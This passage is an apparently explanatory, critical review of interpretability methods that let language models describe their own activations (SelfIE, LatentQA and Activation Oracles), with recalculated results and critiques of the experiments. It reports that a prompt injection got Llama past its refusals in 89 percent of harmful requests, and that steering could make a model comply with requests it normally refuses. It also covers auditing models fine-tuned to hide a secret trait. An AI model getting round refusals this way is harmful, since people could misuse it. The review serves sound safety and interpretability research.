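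At layer 75, the description was that many people would answer yes to this question without hesitation. The SelfIE paper cautiously concludes that the "Yes" might come from conforming to majority opinion. But at layer 76, one description was the maxim that the needs of the many outweigh the needs of the few, and another was about sacrificing one person to save others. These suggest an ordinary weighing of lives instead, and the example doesn't show which explanation is correct.

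The layer-75 activation also comes from the question mark after "Do you pull the lever?". An activation this close to the output may have shifted towards predicting the next tokens, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggested for the late layers they studied. The sentence about what many people would answer could then be a likely continuation of the text, such as the next line of an article about the trolley problem, rather than a reason for the model's choice.

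For the third example, Chen and colleagues made up a researcher. They combined Donald Duck and Lightning McQueen into "Donald McQueen" and asked about his research interest at Columbia. Llama replied that he was a professor of psychiatry who studies neural circuits. The readings along the way were:

| Layer | Position | Description, in short |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | "Mc" | finding a McDonald's restaurant in Scotland |
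| 45 | end of "McQueen" | a great-grandfather, John McLean, born in Inverness in 1844 |
| 50 | end of "McQueen" | Dr. McLean's research on psychedelics for mental disorders |
| 65 | end of "McQueen" | Dr. McQueen's research on cannabis as a cancer treatment |

According to the SelfIE paper, the model associates "Mc" with Scotland, and then Scotland with a doctor who has a similar name, McLean. It then applies information about McLean to McQueen and describes McQueen as a psychiatrist.

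The layer-50 description seems to anticipate the answer, since the question never mentions mental health. The other descriptions are harder to believe. "McDonald's" is a very common continuation of "Mc", so that description may simply complete the word, as Pythia's verbalizer did when it turned an early activation at "Great" into Great Britain. It would be surprising if Llama represented a birth in Inverness in 1844 while answering this question. The last description is about cancer, which breaks the chain just before it is supposed to reach psychiatry.

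Nobody knows independently what Llama represented at layer 50 in any of the three examples, so readers can't tell a correct description from an invented one. The relevancy score only helps show whether the activation caused the words. A causal test could go further, for instance by deleting the direction for "McLean" from the activation and checking whether the psychiatrist disappears from the answer.

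In one analysis in the paper's appendix, Chen and colleagues go beyond single cases and examine 100 scenarios in which Llama chose to deceive. They defined seven categories of thought, took the 100 descriptions most similar to each, and plotted the layers these came from. They report a clear progression from lower to higher layers. But the procedure selects 100 descriptions for every category even if none is a good match. It also includes only scenarios with deception, so the progression might look the same when the model is honest.

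### Supervised Control: training a layer to produce a chosen activation

A description of what a layer's output represents may also help researchers change that output. Chen and colleagues propose two ways to do this, both of which alter the weights of a single layer. This takes little compute even in a 70-billion-parameter model, because training needs gradients for only that layer.

Supervised Control replaces one activation with another. In the paper's illustration, the model completes "Highest mountain in the world is located in" with "Himalayas", and SelfIE describes an activation along the way as Everest. The researcher looks for an activation from another prompt that SelfIE describes as Denali, the highest mountain in Alaska, and uses it as the target v. Training then adjusts the layer's weights θ to minimize

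L(θ) = ‖v − f_θ(h)ᵢ‖²

where h is the input to the layer and f_θ(h)ᵢ is its output at position i. After the edit, the layer writes something close to v, and the model completes the sentence with "Alaska". For the main experiments, a second loss term penalizes changes to the layer's output on Wikipedia text, to protect the rest of what the model knows.

The largest test used 844 facts from the CounterFact dataset, all of which Llama could state correctly. For each fact, Chen and colleagues picked a false answer at random and tried to make the model give it. They edited the first two layers in which SelfIE's descriptions contained the original answer. The efficacy score is how often the edited model gives the new answer, and the paraphrase score is how often it does so when the prompt is reworded. The specificity score is how often it still answers an unrelated question correctly.

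The other methods in the comparison were ordinary fine-tuning, RepE (which steers a model along a direction found from many examples) and ROME (which rewrites a fact inside one MLP):

| Method | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Specificity (%) | Harmonic mean, printed (%) | Harmonic mean, recalculated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 82.12 | 12.40 | 54.39 | 26.98 | 27.0 |
| RepE | 10.10 | 3.01 | 98.01 | 6.80 | 6.8 |
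| ROME | 50.95 | 33.29 | 94.94 | 56.92 | 49.8 |
| Supervised Control | 58.40 | 36.12 | 90.43 | 59.77 | 53.7 |

These figures come from the preprint, where two of the four printed harmonic means do not match their three components. Recalculating them gives 53.7 for Supervised Control and 49.8 for ROME, and the ranking stays the same.

Supervised Control leads ROME by three to seven points on the first two scores and trails it by about four on specificity. But both baselines were restricted. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer because going further in a model of this size took too much compute, and they could apply ROME only to the final five layers because it needs gradients to find its editing target. The result is better evidence for their claim that Supervised Control needs little compute than for a claim that it edits better.

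Supervised Control can also change open-ended ideas as well as single facts. In one example, eight updates to layer 3 made the model treat "molotov cocktail" as the name of a drink. When told that someone had gone to hospital because of a molotov cocktail, the edited model suggested alcohol poisoning, so the edit affected its inferences as well as its definition of the term.

In a larger test, the prompts described imaginary scenarios and told the model that it must hold humans more important than aliens. Chen and colleagues edited layer 6 with one input activation and one target activation, which SelfIE described in terms of equal worth. Two updates took 20 seconds. These are the model's answers on 100 scenarios that played no part in the edit:

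| Condition | Humans first (%) | Equal (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| After the edit | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Edit with random activations | 95 | 1 | 4 |

The last row shows that not just any disturbance of layer 6 has this effect, but it doesn't show that SelfIE's descriptions were needed. The target activation came from a prompt stating that aliens are as important as humans and deserve equal treatment, so a researcher could have guessed its content without SelfIE. The fact-editing targets likewise came from prompts that stated the new answer. A better control would use activations from the same prompts without consulting SelfIE, but the paper doesn't report one.

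### Reinforcement Control: rewarding a layer by its description

Unlike Supervised Control, Reinforcement Control needs no target activation, only a judge, which can be a person or a language model. SelfIE describes a layer's output h̃, and the judge gives the description a reward R, which is positive if the description is desirable and negative if it is undesirable.

Training can't pass gradients through a piece of text or a verdict on it. Chen and colleagues therefore use a substitute loss:

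L = −R · h̃ᵀ sg(h̃) / ‖sg(h̃)‖²

The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats h̃ as a constant in those places. The fraction always equals 1, so the loss equals −R, and only its gradient matters. The gradient with respect to h̃ is −R h̃ / ‖h̃‖².

Suppose h̃ = (3, 4), so ‖h̃‖² = 25, and the judge returns R = −1. The gradient is (0.12, 0.16). If training could move the activation directly, a step of size 5 would take it to (2.4, 3.2), which is 20 percent shorter and points the same way. Training therefore pushes the layer to shrink its output after a bad description and enlarge it after a good one, but the loss contains no information about what should appear instead. In practice, training changes the layer's weights, which also affect other positions and inputs, so the activation does not move this neatly.

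Llama refuses a plain request for instructions on making an incendiary weapon, but when Chen and colleagues used SelfIE to describe the activations behind the refusal, the descriptions listed suitable materials. The researchers take this as evidence that safety training had hidden the harmful knowledge without removing it.

The interpretation prompt was a request to name the materials mentioned in the message. Llama was also the verbalizer, so it could have supplied the materials from its own weights even if the activation encoded only the weapon's name. The descriptions therefore show that Llama's weights contain this knowledge, but they don't establish that its activations represented the materials while it refused.

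For the edit, Llama itself acted as judge. It returned −1 if a description of a layer-15 activation contained harmful objects and +1 otherwise. After eight updates on this single request, Chen and colleagues tested the model on 388 other harmful requests, with and without a prompt injection, which is added text designed to get around a model's refusals:

| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
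| Harmful responses, plain request | 1.84 | 1.79 |
| Harmful responses, with prompt injection | 89.06 | 4.4 |
| Known facts still correct | 100 | 95.85 |

A drop from 89 to 4 percent is large for eight updates on one prompt, and the test requests covered different harms, such as credit card fraud. The title "erasing harmful knowledge" therefore seems doubtful, because removing knowledge of one weapon should not make the model refuse to explain fraud. It seems more likely that the edit strengthened a general tendency to refuse, or disabled the injection, which had the same form in every test. The results include no comparison with a simpler edit of layer 15 and no measure of how often the edited model refuses harmless requests.

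The descriptions also became harmless after the edit, but this is weak evidence that the activations changed. SelfIE inserts activations at layer 3, so the interpretation run also passes through the edited layer 15. If Chen and colleagues used the edited model to describe itself, as the method prescribes, the edit changed the model writing the descriptions as well as the activations being described. Using the original model to describe the edited model's activations would separate the two effects.

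### Later tests of the untrained method

SelfIE has become the standard baseline for trained verbalizers, usually a weak one. For example, it scored low on the LatentQA paper's test of identifying personas. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. Its method keeps the language model frozen and trains only an adapter, a small map f that transforms the activation before injection.

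Pepper and colleagues' untrained baseline differs from the original SelfIE in that it inserts the vector at layer 0, in place of the placeholder's embedding, and multiplies it by a scale factor α, so f(h) = αh. In one test, they ran Llama-3.1-8B on prompts about Wikipedia topics, such as "Tell me about [topic]", saved an activation from layer 19 and subtracted the average over all topics. They then used a text-embedding model to compare the description generated from each vector with the topics. Untrained SelfIE, with six scales to choose from, produced a description closest to the right topic in 1.3 percent of cases, compared with 93.7 percent for the best adapter.

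A much simpler adapter, f(h) = αh + b, with one number α and one constant vector b, also did well, reaching 79.4 percent. Since b is the same for every topic, it can't supply information about which topic h represents. That information must already have been in h, in a form that the untrained verbalizer could not use.

This is some evidence against the idea that layers share one representation, at least in its strong form. It may also be a somewhat unfair test of SelfIE, because Chen and colleagues inserted whole activations. Subtracting the average removes what the activations have in common, and b may partly restore it.

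Choosing the scale is also difficult. Pepper and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kharlapenko and colleagues, who found that different vectors need different scales and that most give accurate descriptions only within a narrow range. The text stays fluent outside that range, so readers can't tell from the writing that the description is unreliable.

Pepper and colleagues illustrate this with a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of directions, each ideally with one meaning. The feature responds to code that defines event handlers. Untrained SelfIE described it as a small hill at scale 1, an alarm or notification device at scale 2 and a formal meeting at scale 3. To check these descriptions, they asked a model to write texts that fit each one and measured how often the feature became active on those texts. The rates were 0, 17 and 3 percent,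 compared with 98 to 100 percent for the trained adapter's descriptions.

They picked this example for its contrast, and untrained SelfIE does better on average. On Llama-3.3-70B, close in size to the model that Chen and colleagues used, it reached 48.1 percent on the same measure. The features' existing labels, which a language model had written from example texts, reached 50.0 percent, and the best adapter reached 69.7 percent. So untrained descriptions can carry information about a vector, particularly in a large model and with several scales to choose from.

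Chen and colleagues wanted to see intermediate steps that the model doesn't write down, and another experiment comes closest to that aim. It used 500 questions such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", which Llama-3.1-8B answers with "Athens" without mentioning Plato. Pepper and colleagues generated ten descriptions of every activation in the prompt and searched them for the missing name. Untrained SelfIE produced it at least once for 56.4 percent of the questions, and the trained adapter for 91.0 percent. Linear probes, one for each layer, found it for 85.6 percent.

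The untrained figure depends on many attempts. A 15-token prompt in this 32-layer model gives 480 activations and 4,800 descriptions. On questions where both versions of SelfIE succeeded, only 0.38 percent of the untrained descriptions contained the name, which would be about 18 descriptions for such a prompt. Someone who did not know to look for "Plato" would have had little reason to pick those 18.

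Even when the verbalizer correctly writes "Plato", the target model may not have computed that name while producing "Athens". The test includes only questions for which the model can name the author when asked directly, so an activation that encodes "the author of The Republic" may be enough for the verbalizer to supply the name.

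## LatentQA: training a model to answer questions about activations

SelfIE relies on a language model's ability to interpret activations without being trained to do so. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) trains a model for this purpose. The task, also called LatentQA, is to take activations and any question about them in ordinary language, and to answer in ordinary language. "Latents" are activations, and QA stands for question answering. The task is based on visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about a picture.

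Patchscopes and SelfIE already perform LatentQA by this definition. Pan and colleagues add a dataset of activations paired with questions and answers, and a fine-tuning method, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), that trains a verbalizer, which they call a decoder. They posted a first version of the paper in December 2024, so work from 2025 already builds on it.

Like a linear probe, LIT needs labelled activations, but its labels are sentences, and a single verbalizer is meant to also answer questions that are not in the training set. Pan and colleagues focus on questions about what the target model will do next, such as whether it will flatter the user, which the verbalizer has to answer from activations on the current prompt.

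### Why untrained verbalizers are brittle

The lowest layers of a language model normally receive token embeddings, which differ from an activation taken from layer 15. Pan and colleagues attribute the brittleness of SelfIE and Patchscopes to this mismatch.

Inserting the activation at the layer it came from reduces the mismatch but leaves fewer layers to process it. In the Patchscopes attribute tests, Ghandeharioun and colleagues had the most success when the source and target layers were both in the early-to-middle part of the network, and less when either was late.

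Small changes in the prompt's wording also matter a great deal. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) used an untrained readout on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, inserting averaged activations from a document. The model replied that the document was empty when the prompt asked for its specific topic, but when the prompt was the opening "The following is a scientific abstract", the continuation carried information about the topic. Even with the best settings, 100 of 500 readings collapsed into repetition.

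The untrained model often treats the question as an ordinary one and ignores the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) gives an example from the LatentQA dataset. The question was how the assistant would express itself, and the reference answer mentioned metaphors from art and design. An untrained Llama with an injected activation wrote about text-to-speech and machine learning algorithms, as a chatbot might when describing chatbots in general. After LIT, Llama gave the reference answer almost word for word, so the item may have been among its training examples.

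### Building the dataset

Nobody knows what an arbitrary activation contains, so there are no ready-made descriptions to train on. Pan and colleagues instead give the target model an instruction that should produce a known behaviour, save the resulting activations, and label them with that behaviour.

In LatentQA's running example, the user asks "What color is the sky?". The model would answer this question alone in its default style, leaving nothing to describe, so the prompt begins with an instruction, "Imagine you are a pirate". LatentQA calls this instruction the control, the question about the sky the stimulus, and the reply, "It be blue, matey", the completion. The training item consists of activations from this text, the question "How will the assistant speak?" and the answer "Like a pirate".

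OpenAI's o1-preview wrote most of the data. The researchers started from a handwritten list of controls, had o1-preview invent several thousand more, and removed near-duplicates. It then expanded each control into a short dialogue and wrote questions and answers about the dialogue. The finished dataset has 16,732 items:

| Type of control | What the control does | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive QA | Gives the model some information, such as a story about space | 8,703 |
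| Goals | Sets an aim, such as using alliteration in the next sentence | 4,670 |
| Personas | Tells the model to behave like a certain character | 3,359 |

So just over half of the items are about information stated in the prompt, and the rest are about behaviour.

Some questions are about the behaviour itself and others are about its implications. For example, one control is an instruction to convey a brief sense of "triumphant hubris". A descriptive question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer mentions self-assured victory. A reasoning question is how the model will talk about past difficulties, and the answer is that it will recount them with superiority and ease. For the reasoning question, o1-preview inferred the answer from the instruction. The procedure doesn't include testing that answer by asking the target model about past difficulties.

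The instructions also require o1-preview to avoid stimuli that reveal the control. For example, if the goal is to ask a paradoxical question, the user message can just ask for any interesting thoughts, but it shouldn't mention a fascination with brain teasers. Without this rule, the verbalizer could infer the goal from the user's message.

### Hiding the instruction

In early experiments, verbalizers trained on a simple version of this dataset often failed to generalize, so Pan and colleagues made three changes. They don't report how much each change contributed.

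The most important change is that, for part of the training data, Pan and colleagues leave out the activations at the control's tokens and supply only those at later positions. The residual stream at the token "pirate" still contains that token's embedding, so a verbalizer that receives this activation can answer the question by recognizing one word. The words "What color is the sky?" have nothing to do with pirates, so if their activations contain information about a pirate, attention must have carried it over from the control.

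This rules out the easiest shortcut, but a milder form of it remains. The activation at "sky" might encode a plan to speak like a pirate, or only the fact that the word "pirate" appeared earlier in the prompt. The verbalizer's answer is scored as correct in both cases, so training doesn't reward it for distinguishing them.

The next change was to vary which activations the verbalizer receives. The dataset has three versions:

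| Activations supplied | What they can reveal |
|---|---|
| Control | The words of the instruction itself |
| Stimulus | Whatever attention has carried over from the instruction |
| Stimulus and completion | The same, plus the words of the reply |

The prompt reveals the label in the control version, and the reply already contains "matey" in the last version. Only the stimulus version requires the verbalizer to predict a behaviour that does not appear in the visible tokens.

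The last change deals with cases where the model doesn't follow its instructions. A model told to imagine being a pirate sometimes answers normally, which makes the label "Like a pirate" wrong. Pan and colleagues strengthened the wording of some controls. For others, they had o1-preview write the completion because it follows such instructions better than the target model does.

Using o1-preview makes the dialogues consistent with their labels, but the labels then describe how o1-preview responded to the instruction, and Llama might have responded differently. Even if Llama's activations on the stimulus showed that it was about to ignore the instruction, training would still push the verbalizer to answer "Like a pirate". This is a weakness for auditing, where the interesting cases are models that don't follow their prompts.

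### Latent Interpretation Tuning

In LIT, the verbalizer starts out as a copy of the target model, which in the main experiments is Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The target's weights stay fixed. Training on one item goes as follows:

1. The target model runs on the text, and the researchers save its layer-15 activations at the chosen positions, typically about 50 vectors with 4,096 entries each.
2. The verbalizer receives a prompt made of the same number of placeholder tokens, followed by the question.
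3. At layer 0, the saved activations replace those of the placeholders.
4. Training adjusts a LoRA adapter in the verbalizer to make the correct answer more probable.

The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the answer:

L(φ) = −Σₜ log P_φ(aₜ | H, q, a₍<ₜ₎)

H stands for the inserted activations, q for the question, aₜ for the answer's tokens and φ for the adapter's weights. If the verbalizer gives "Like" a probability of 0.8, "a" 0.9 and "pirate" 0.1, counting each word as one token, their terms in the loss are 0.22, 0.11 and 2.30. Most of the loss comes from "pirate", the one word that can't be guessed from the question, so training changes the adapter mainly to make that word more likely.

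SelfIE and Patchscopes usually work with a single activation, whereas LIT gives the verbalizer a sequence of them. The verbalizer can therefore combine information from many positions, an advantage that makes comparisons with the older methods uneven.

Pan and colleagues chose the two layers by training a verbalizer for each of 25 combinations and measuring its loss on new data. These are 15 of the results (lower is better):

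| Activations read from | Inserted at layer 0 | Inserted at layer 15 | Inserted at layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 1.165 | 1.374 | 1.564 |
| Layer 7 | 1.114 | 1.119 | 1.311 |
| Layer 15 | 1.013 | 1.076 | 1.269 |
| Layer 22 | 1.039 | 1.102 | 1.268 |
| Layer 30 | 1.067 | 1.129 | 1.261 |

(The table's caption calls these figures perplexities, but a perplexity of 1.013 would mean near-certainty about every token. The description of the experiment calls them losses, which is far more plausible.)

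Reading at layer 15 and inserting at layer 0 gave the lowest loss. Pan and colleagues explain that the middle layers have the richest representations of meaning, and that inserting at the bottom gives the verbalizer the most layers to process them. This combination has the severe mismatch that causes problems for untrained methods, but the adapter can learn to compensate for it.

In the first row of the table, the verbalizer reads activations from layer 0, which contain little beyond the identity of their tokens, yet it still reaches a loss of 1.165. That corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 31 percent per answer token, compared with 36 percent for the best combination. Much of the evaluation therefore seems answerable from the visible words and from knowing how such answers usually sound. The difference may still be large on the few words that matter, as in the pirate example.

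### Identifying hidden personas

For the main reading test, Pan and colleagues placed a hidden system prompt of the form "Pretend you are X" before the target model's conversation. The user then gave one of five ordinary instructions, the same five for every persona. None of the personas had appeared in the verbalizer's training.

The verbalizer received activations from the user's message only, so it did not get those at the position of the name. It answered questions such as "What is the assistant's persona?", and GPT-4 used the answers to pick a name from a list of 25. The easy list mixes fictional characters, scientists and political figures, including Mickey Mouse and Cleopatra. For the hard list, which has only scientists, the verbalizer also had to name the assistant's most famous discovery.

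One baseline was SelfIE, with GPT-4 again choosing the name. The other was GPT-4 alone, which read the user's message and the model's reply.

| Margin of LIT over | Easy list (points) | Hard list (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reading the dialogue | 2.7 | 18.7 |
| SelfIE | 76 | 77.3 |

LIT scored 100 percent on the easy list and 92 percent on the hard one. The decimals in its margins over GPT-4 are consistent with three runs of 25 personas. If so, LIT got 2 more answers right than GPT-4 out of 75 on the easy list and 14 more on the hard one.

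The scoring was somewhat lenient for every method, because GPT-4 had up to five guesses. If it picked the wrong name, the researchers ran the method on another of the five dialogues, added the result and let GPT-4 choose again. Five different random guesses from a list of 25 names would include the right one 20 percent of the time. SelfIE's scores, calculated from the margins, are about 24 and 15 percent, so it hardly did better than guessing.

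In one hard case, the target model had to pretend to be Claude Shannon, and its reply hinted at codebreaking. GPT-4 could not tell from the dialogue alone whether the persona was Shannon or Alan Turing, but the verbalizer could. Pan and colleagues present this as information that cannot be determined from the inputs.

That is true of the inputs GPT-4 saw, but the target model's system prompt contained Shannon's name. The model's activations on the user's message could draw on that prompt through attention, while GPT-4 had to infer the persona from the reply's content and style. So the verbalizer's advantage over GPT-4 comes mostly from its indirect access to the hidden prompt. The experiment does show that later activations preserve the persona well enough for a trained verbalizer to name it. This is useful to someone who has the activations but not the prompt, though developers auditing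 their own model will usually have both.

This test does not include a linear probe. According to a footnote, a probe would require knowing the personas in advance. But GPT-4 chooses from a known list of 25, so one could train a 25-way probe on labelled activations for them. The verbalizer's advantage over such a probe is that it needed no examples of these personas.

### Attributes, and a baseline from another model

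The second reading test repeats part of the Patchscopes experiment on attributes. For a phrase that mentions LeBron James, for example, the verbalizer has to identify the sport he plays. Pan and colleagues average accuracy over activations from the first 15 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

They report that LIT beats linear probes by an average of 32.2 points and Patchscopes by 38.2. They ran Patchscopes themselves on Llama, but copied the probe's scores from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who had measured them on the older GPT-J. The next table separates the two models and adds the scores that Patchscopes had on GPT-J:

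| Relation | Probe, GPT-J (%) | Patchscope, GPT-J (%) | Patchscope, Llama (%) | LIT, Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 17.7 | 51.0 | 24.3 | 86.9 |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1 | 63.8 | 36.2 | 68.9 |
| Athlete's position | 75.9 | 72.2 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8 | 46.3 | 28.9 | 90.4 |
| Company that makes a product | 58.9 | 63.2 | 28.0 | 71.5 |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5 | 18.4 | 24.6 | 39.2 |
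| Average | 38.2 | 52.5 | 32.2 | 70.4 |

The 32.2-point margin over probes comes from testing each decoder on a different model's activations, so it can't support *LatentQA*'s conclusion that a language model reads activations better than a linear probe does.

The other conditions differ as well. Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave the probe only the subject's last token, while LIT gets every token of the phrase. They averaged the probe's accuracy over all layers instead of the first 15. The probe was also at a disadvantage because it had too few training examples. *Patchscopes* reports its margins of error as standard deviations, but the table in *LatentQA* presents the same numbers as 99 percent confidence intervals.

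Patchscopes averages 20 points lower on Llama than on GPT-J, although the method is nominally the same, so the choice of model and set-up can matter this much. A fair comparison would require training probes on Llama's activations, using the same tokens and layers as LIT.

LIT scores about 11 points below even this handicapped probe on athletes' positions. Because there are few possible answers, a linear classifier may be enough for this task.

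The comparison with Patchscopes on Llama is sounder, since both methods are applied to the same model. Pan and colleagues take the gain over Patchscopes as evidence that training matters. The gain also shows that the verbalizer can handle new questions, because the training data contains none of this kind. But part of the gain comes from the fact that the verbalizer receives more activations than Patchscopes does.

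The evidence on whether others can reproduce the result is mixed. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and checkpoint. Li and colleagues trained their own verbalizer on the dataset, using Llama-3.1-8B, and averaged 64 percent on the six relations, close to the original 70. But the same model also averaged 64 percent when it was given the text instead of activations.

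### Steering with the verbalizer's gradient

A trained verbalizer can also be run in reverse. Given a question and a desired answer, one can calculate how each entry of the activations would have to change to make that answer more probable. For the question "How will the model speak?" and the answer "Like a pirate", the steering signal is the gradient

g(H) = ∇_H log P_φ(a | H, q)

Adding a small multiple of g(H) to H produces activations that the verbalizer is more likely to describe as those of a pirate.

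SelfIE's Reinforcement Control could only make an activation longer or shorter. LIT fixes the answer beforehand, so the gradient passes through the verbalizer and gives a direction in which to change the activation.

The same calculation works for a linear probe, but the gradient of w·h + b with respect to h is always w, so steering with a probe adds the same vector to every activation. The verbalizer's gradient depends on the current activation, which could matter for a concept that doesn't correspond to a single direction, such as the truth of affirmative and negated sentences in the earlier example.

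In practice, Pan and colleagues don't edit activations while the model is running. They carry the gradient back into the target model's weights, by training a small LoRA adapter in layers 0 to 15:

∇_θ log P_φ(a | H_θ, q) = (∂H_θ/∂θ)ᵀ g(H_θ)

Here θ stands for the adapter's weights and H_θ for the activations they produce. The verbalizer doesn't change during training. Afterward, it is no longer needed, and the steered model takes no more compute to run than before.

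To get the questions and answers for steering, Pan and colleagues write the desired behaviour as a prompt, such as "Please speak like a pirate", run the target model on it, and have the verbalizer answer 15 fixed questions about the resulting activations. These answers become the training targets for a set of unrelated instructions. Using the verbalizer's own answers keeps the wording close to the text it was trained on. Pan and colleagues also found that steering worked better when they applied the loss to each layer from 0 to 15 in turn, although the verbalizer was trained to read only layer 15.

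They tested this on social bias with CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs that differ in a few words, where one sentence expresses a stereotype. An example is that people who live in trailer parks, or in mansions, are alcoholics. One measure is the average gap between the two log-likelihoods. The other is how often the model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable, which would be 50 percent for a model with no overall preference. The comparison includes SFT, which is ordinary fine-tuning on unbiased text, and DPO, which trains the model to prefer unbiased text to biased text:

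| Method | Log-likelihood gap | Stereotype more probable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.05 | 64.3 |
| Prompting | 3.95 | 67.9 |
| RepE | 4.38 | 61.5 |
| SFT | 4.61 | 64.5 |
| DPO | 3.82 | 61.7 |
| LIT | 3.70 | 60.9 |

Pan and colleagues report that LIT is the only method with a statistically significant improvement on both measures. The improvement is modest. One sentence of a pair was typically about 57 times as probable as the other before steering, and about 40 times as probable afterwards. DPO comes close, trailing LIT by 0.12 points on the first measure, where each figure has a margin of error of 0.09, and by 0.8 points on the second, where the margin is 1.2. However, DPO used 2,000 labelled sentences from a very similar dataset, while LIT used no examples of bias.

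RepE made the gap wider, and Pan and colleagues suspect this is because bias is not linearly represented. They don't test this explanation, and another result in the paper's appendix fits it poorly. In that experiment, the model had to continue negative text in a positive tone and positive text in a negative tone. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), RepE reached 3.19 when steering upwards and LIT reached 2.83, barely above the 2.80 of a plain instruction. LIT did better when steering downwards, with 2.41 against RepE's 2.52.

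The most vivid examples imitate Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic steered in 2024 so that it constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge. After LIT steering, Llama answered that the sky is blue, then brought up the bridge's orange color. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended the bridge's toll plaza. Llama steered with RepE made bridge puns and drifted into gibberish. In this comparison, RepE only added a vector to the activations, while LIT retrained weights in 16 layers, so LIT's more fluent text may be due to the kind of edit rather than a better reading of the concept.

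Steering can also overshoot. When Pan and colleagues steered Llama to promote veganism and asked it about the colour of the sky, its answer scolded the user for not listening and never mentioned food. They also found that steering could make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

### Larger models and more data

Pan and colleagues trained verbalizers for Llama-3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The loss on new LatentQA items fell as the models grew. It also fell when they used half of the training data instead of a quarter, and again with the full set. For the three smaller models, they repeated the persona test:

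| Model size | Easy personas (%) | Hard personas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 30 | 12 |
| 3B | 96 | 88 |
| 8B | 100 | 92 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes between 1 and 3 billion parameters. On the hard list, the smallest model does no better than five random guesses, and the largest has little room left to improve, so we can learn little from the test about models with more than 8 billion parameters.

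The target model and the verbalizer increase in size together in these experiments. A larger target may retain clearer information about the persona in its activations, or a larger verbalizer may be better at extracting that information. Training verbalizers of different sizes on the same target would help distinguish these explanations.

LIT also worked on Gemma-3-4b-it, which is from a different model family. It identified 90 percent of the easy personas and 80 percent of the hard ones, while prompting a model with the dialogue identified 76 percent of each. In the bias test, steering lowered Gemma's preference for stereotyped sentences from 57.3 to 47.6 percent. DPO came slightly closer to an even split, at 51.2 percent.

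### Whether good scores rule out invention

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalizer may hallucinate, since nobody has ground-truth descriptions of activations to check it against. They argue that a verbalizer that made things up could not do so well on the reading tasks, and that their verbalizer could not steer the model towards a concept unless it had decoded the concept correctly.

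The reading scores show that the activations influence the answers, because a verbalizer that ignored them could not name 23 of 25 scientists from the same five user messages. But a verbalizer with good average scores can still make things up. The one that did well on currencies got 61 percent of its answers about the constellations of stars wrong. In the persona test, GPT-4 chooses from a list and is told to look for a consensus among several answers, so a false detail doesn't lower the score as long as the right name still fits best.

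Correct answers can also come from the verbalizer's own weights, as in the earlier example of Paris and "the capital of France". Li and colleagues found that verbalizers answer from their own knowledge even when the target model lacks that knowledge.

The argument from steering is stronger in one respect. Optimizing an input to get a particular output from a neural network often produces an odd input that works on that network but is otherwise meaningless. If that had happened here, the verbalizer would have described a love of the Golden Gate Bridge while Llama's behaviour stayed the same. Llama's behaviour did change in the intended way, so the verbalizer must link words to activations in a way that at least roughly matches how Llama uses those activations.

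But steering starts from a concept that a person has chosen and described in a prompt, so it tests whether the verbalizer can tell more of that concept from less. It doesn't measure how often the verbalizer reports things that an activation doesn't contain, which someone needs to know when using the verbalizer to interpret unfamiliar activations.

Suppose a verbalizer correctly names the hidden persona in 92 percent of the conversations that have one, but also names a persona in 30 percent of those that have none. (The 30 percent is invented, because the paper doesn't report this figure.) If 1 conversation in 100 has a hidden persona, the verbalizer is right only about 3 percent of the times it names a persona. It would still score 92 percent on the persona test, because every conversation in that test has a persona.

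The training data may even encourage such false reports. Pan and colleagues added controls because ordinary prompts give the verbalizer nothing notable to describe, and they asked for questions that the dialogue can answer. They describe no training items where the right answer is that the activations show nothing unusual or don't contain the information, so the verbalizer may never have been trained to decline to answer.

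Pan and colleagues give the data's lack of diversity as another limitation, since it has only three types of control. Barez and colleagues also list generalization as an open problem for LatentQA. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes earlier training and testing in this line of work as narrow, so it uses a much broader mixture of tasks.

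## Activation Oracles: broader training and tests on models with hidden traits

LIT trained its verbalizer only on questions about a model's instructions. *Activation Oracles* (posted December 2025; ICML 2026 oral) keeps LIT's basic design and adds two training tasks, for about a million examples in total. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues call the resulting verbalizer an Activation Oracle (AO), and they want it to answer questions very different from those in its training data.

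The main tests of Activation Oracles use models that researchers fine-tuned to have a hidden trait, such as knowledge of a secret word. The oracle is trained only on activations from the model before this fine-tuning. If it can still identify the trait, fine-tuning must have changed the activations in a way the oracle can decode.

### The oracle prompt and the injection rule

A prompt for the oracle gives the number of the layer that the activations come from, then one placeholder token per activation, then a question. For three activations from layer 18 of a model that has read a film review, it could be:

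Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

The three question marks after the colon are the placeholders. Because the layer is given in the prompt, a single oracle can learn to read activations from several layers, whereas LIT's verbalizer learned to read only layer 15.

Injection takes place after the oracle's second layer, which is layer 1 when counting starts at 0. If h is the placeholder's own activation at that point and v is the activation from the target model, the oracle continues with

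h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes it as long as the placeholder's activation. For example, if h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (80, 60), with length 100, then v / ‖v‖ is (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying by 5 gives (4, 3), so h′ is (3, 4) + (4, 3) = (7, 7).

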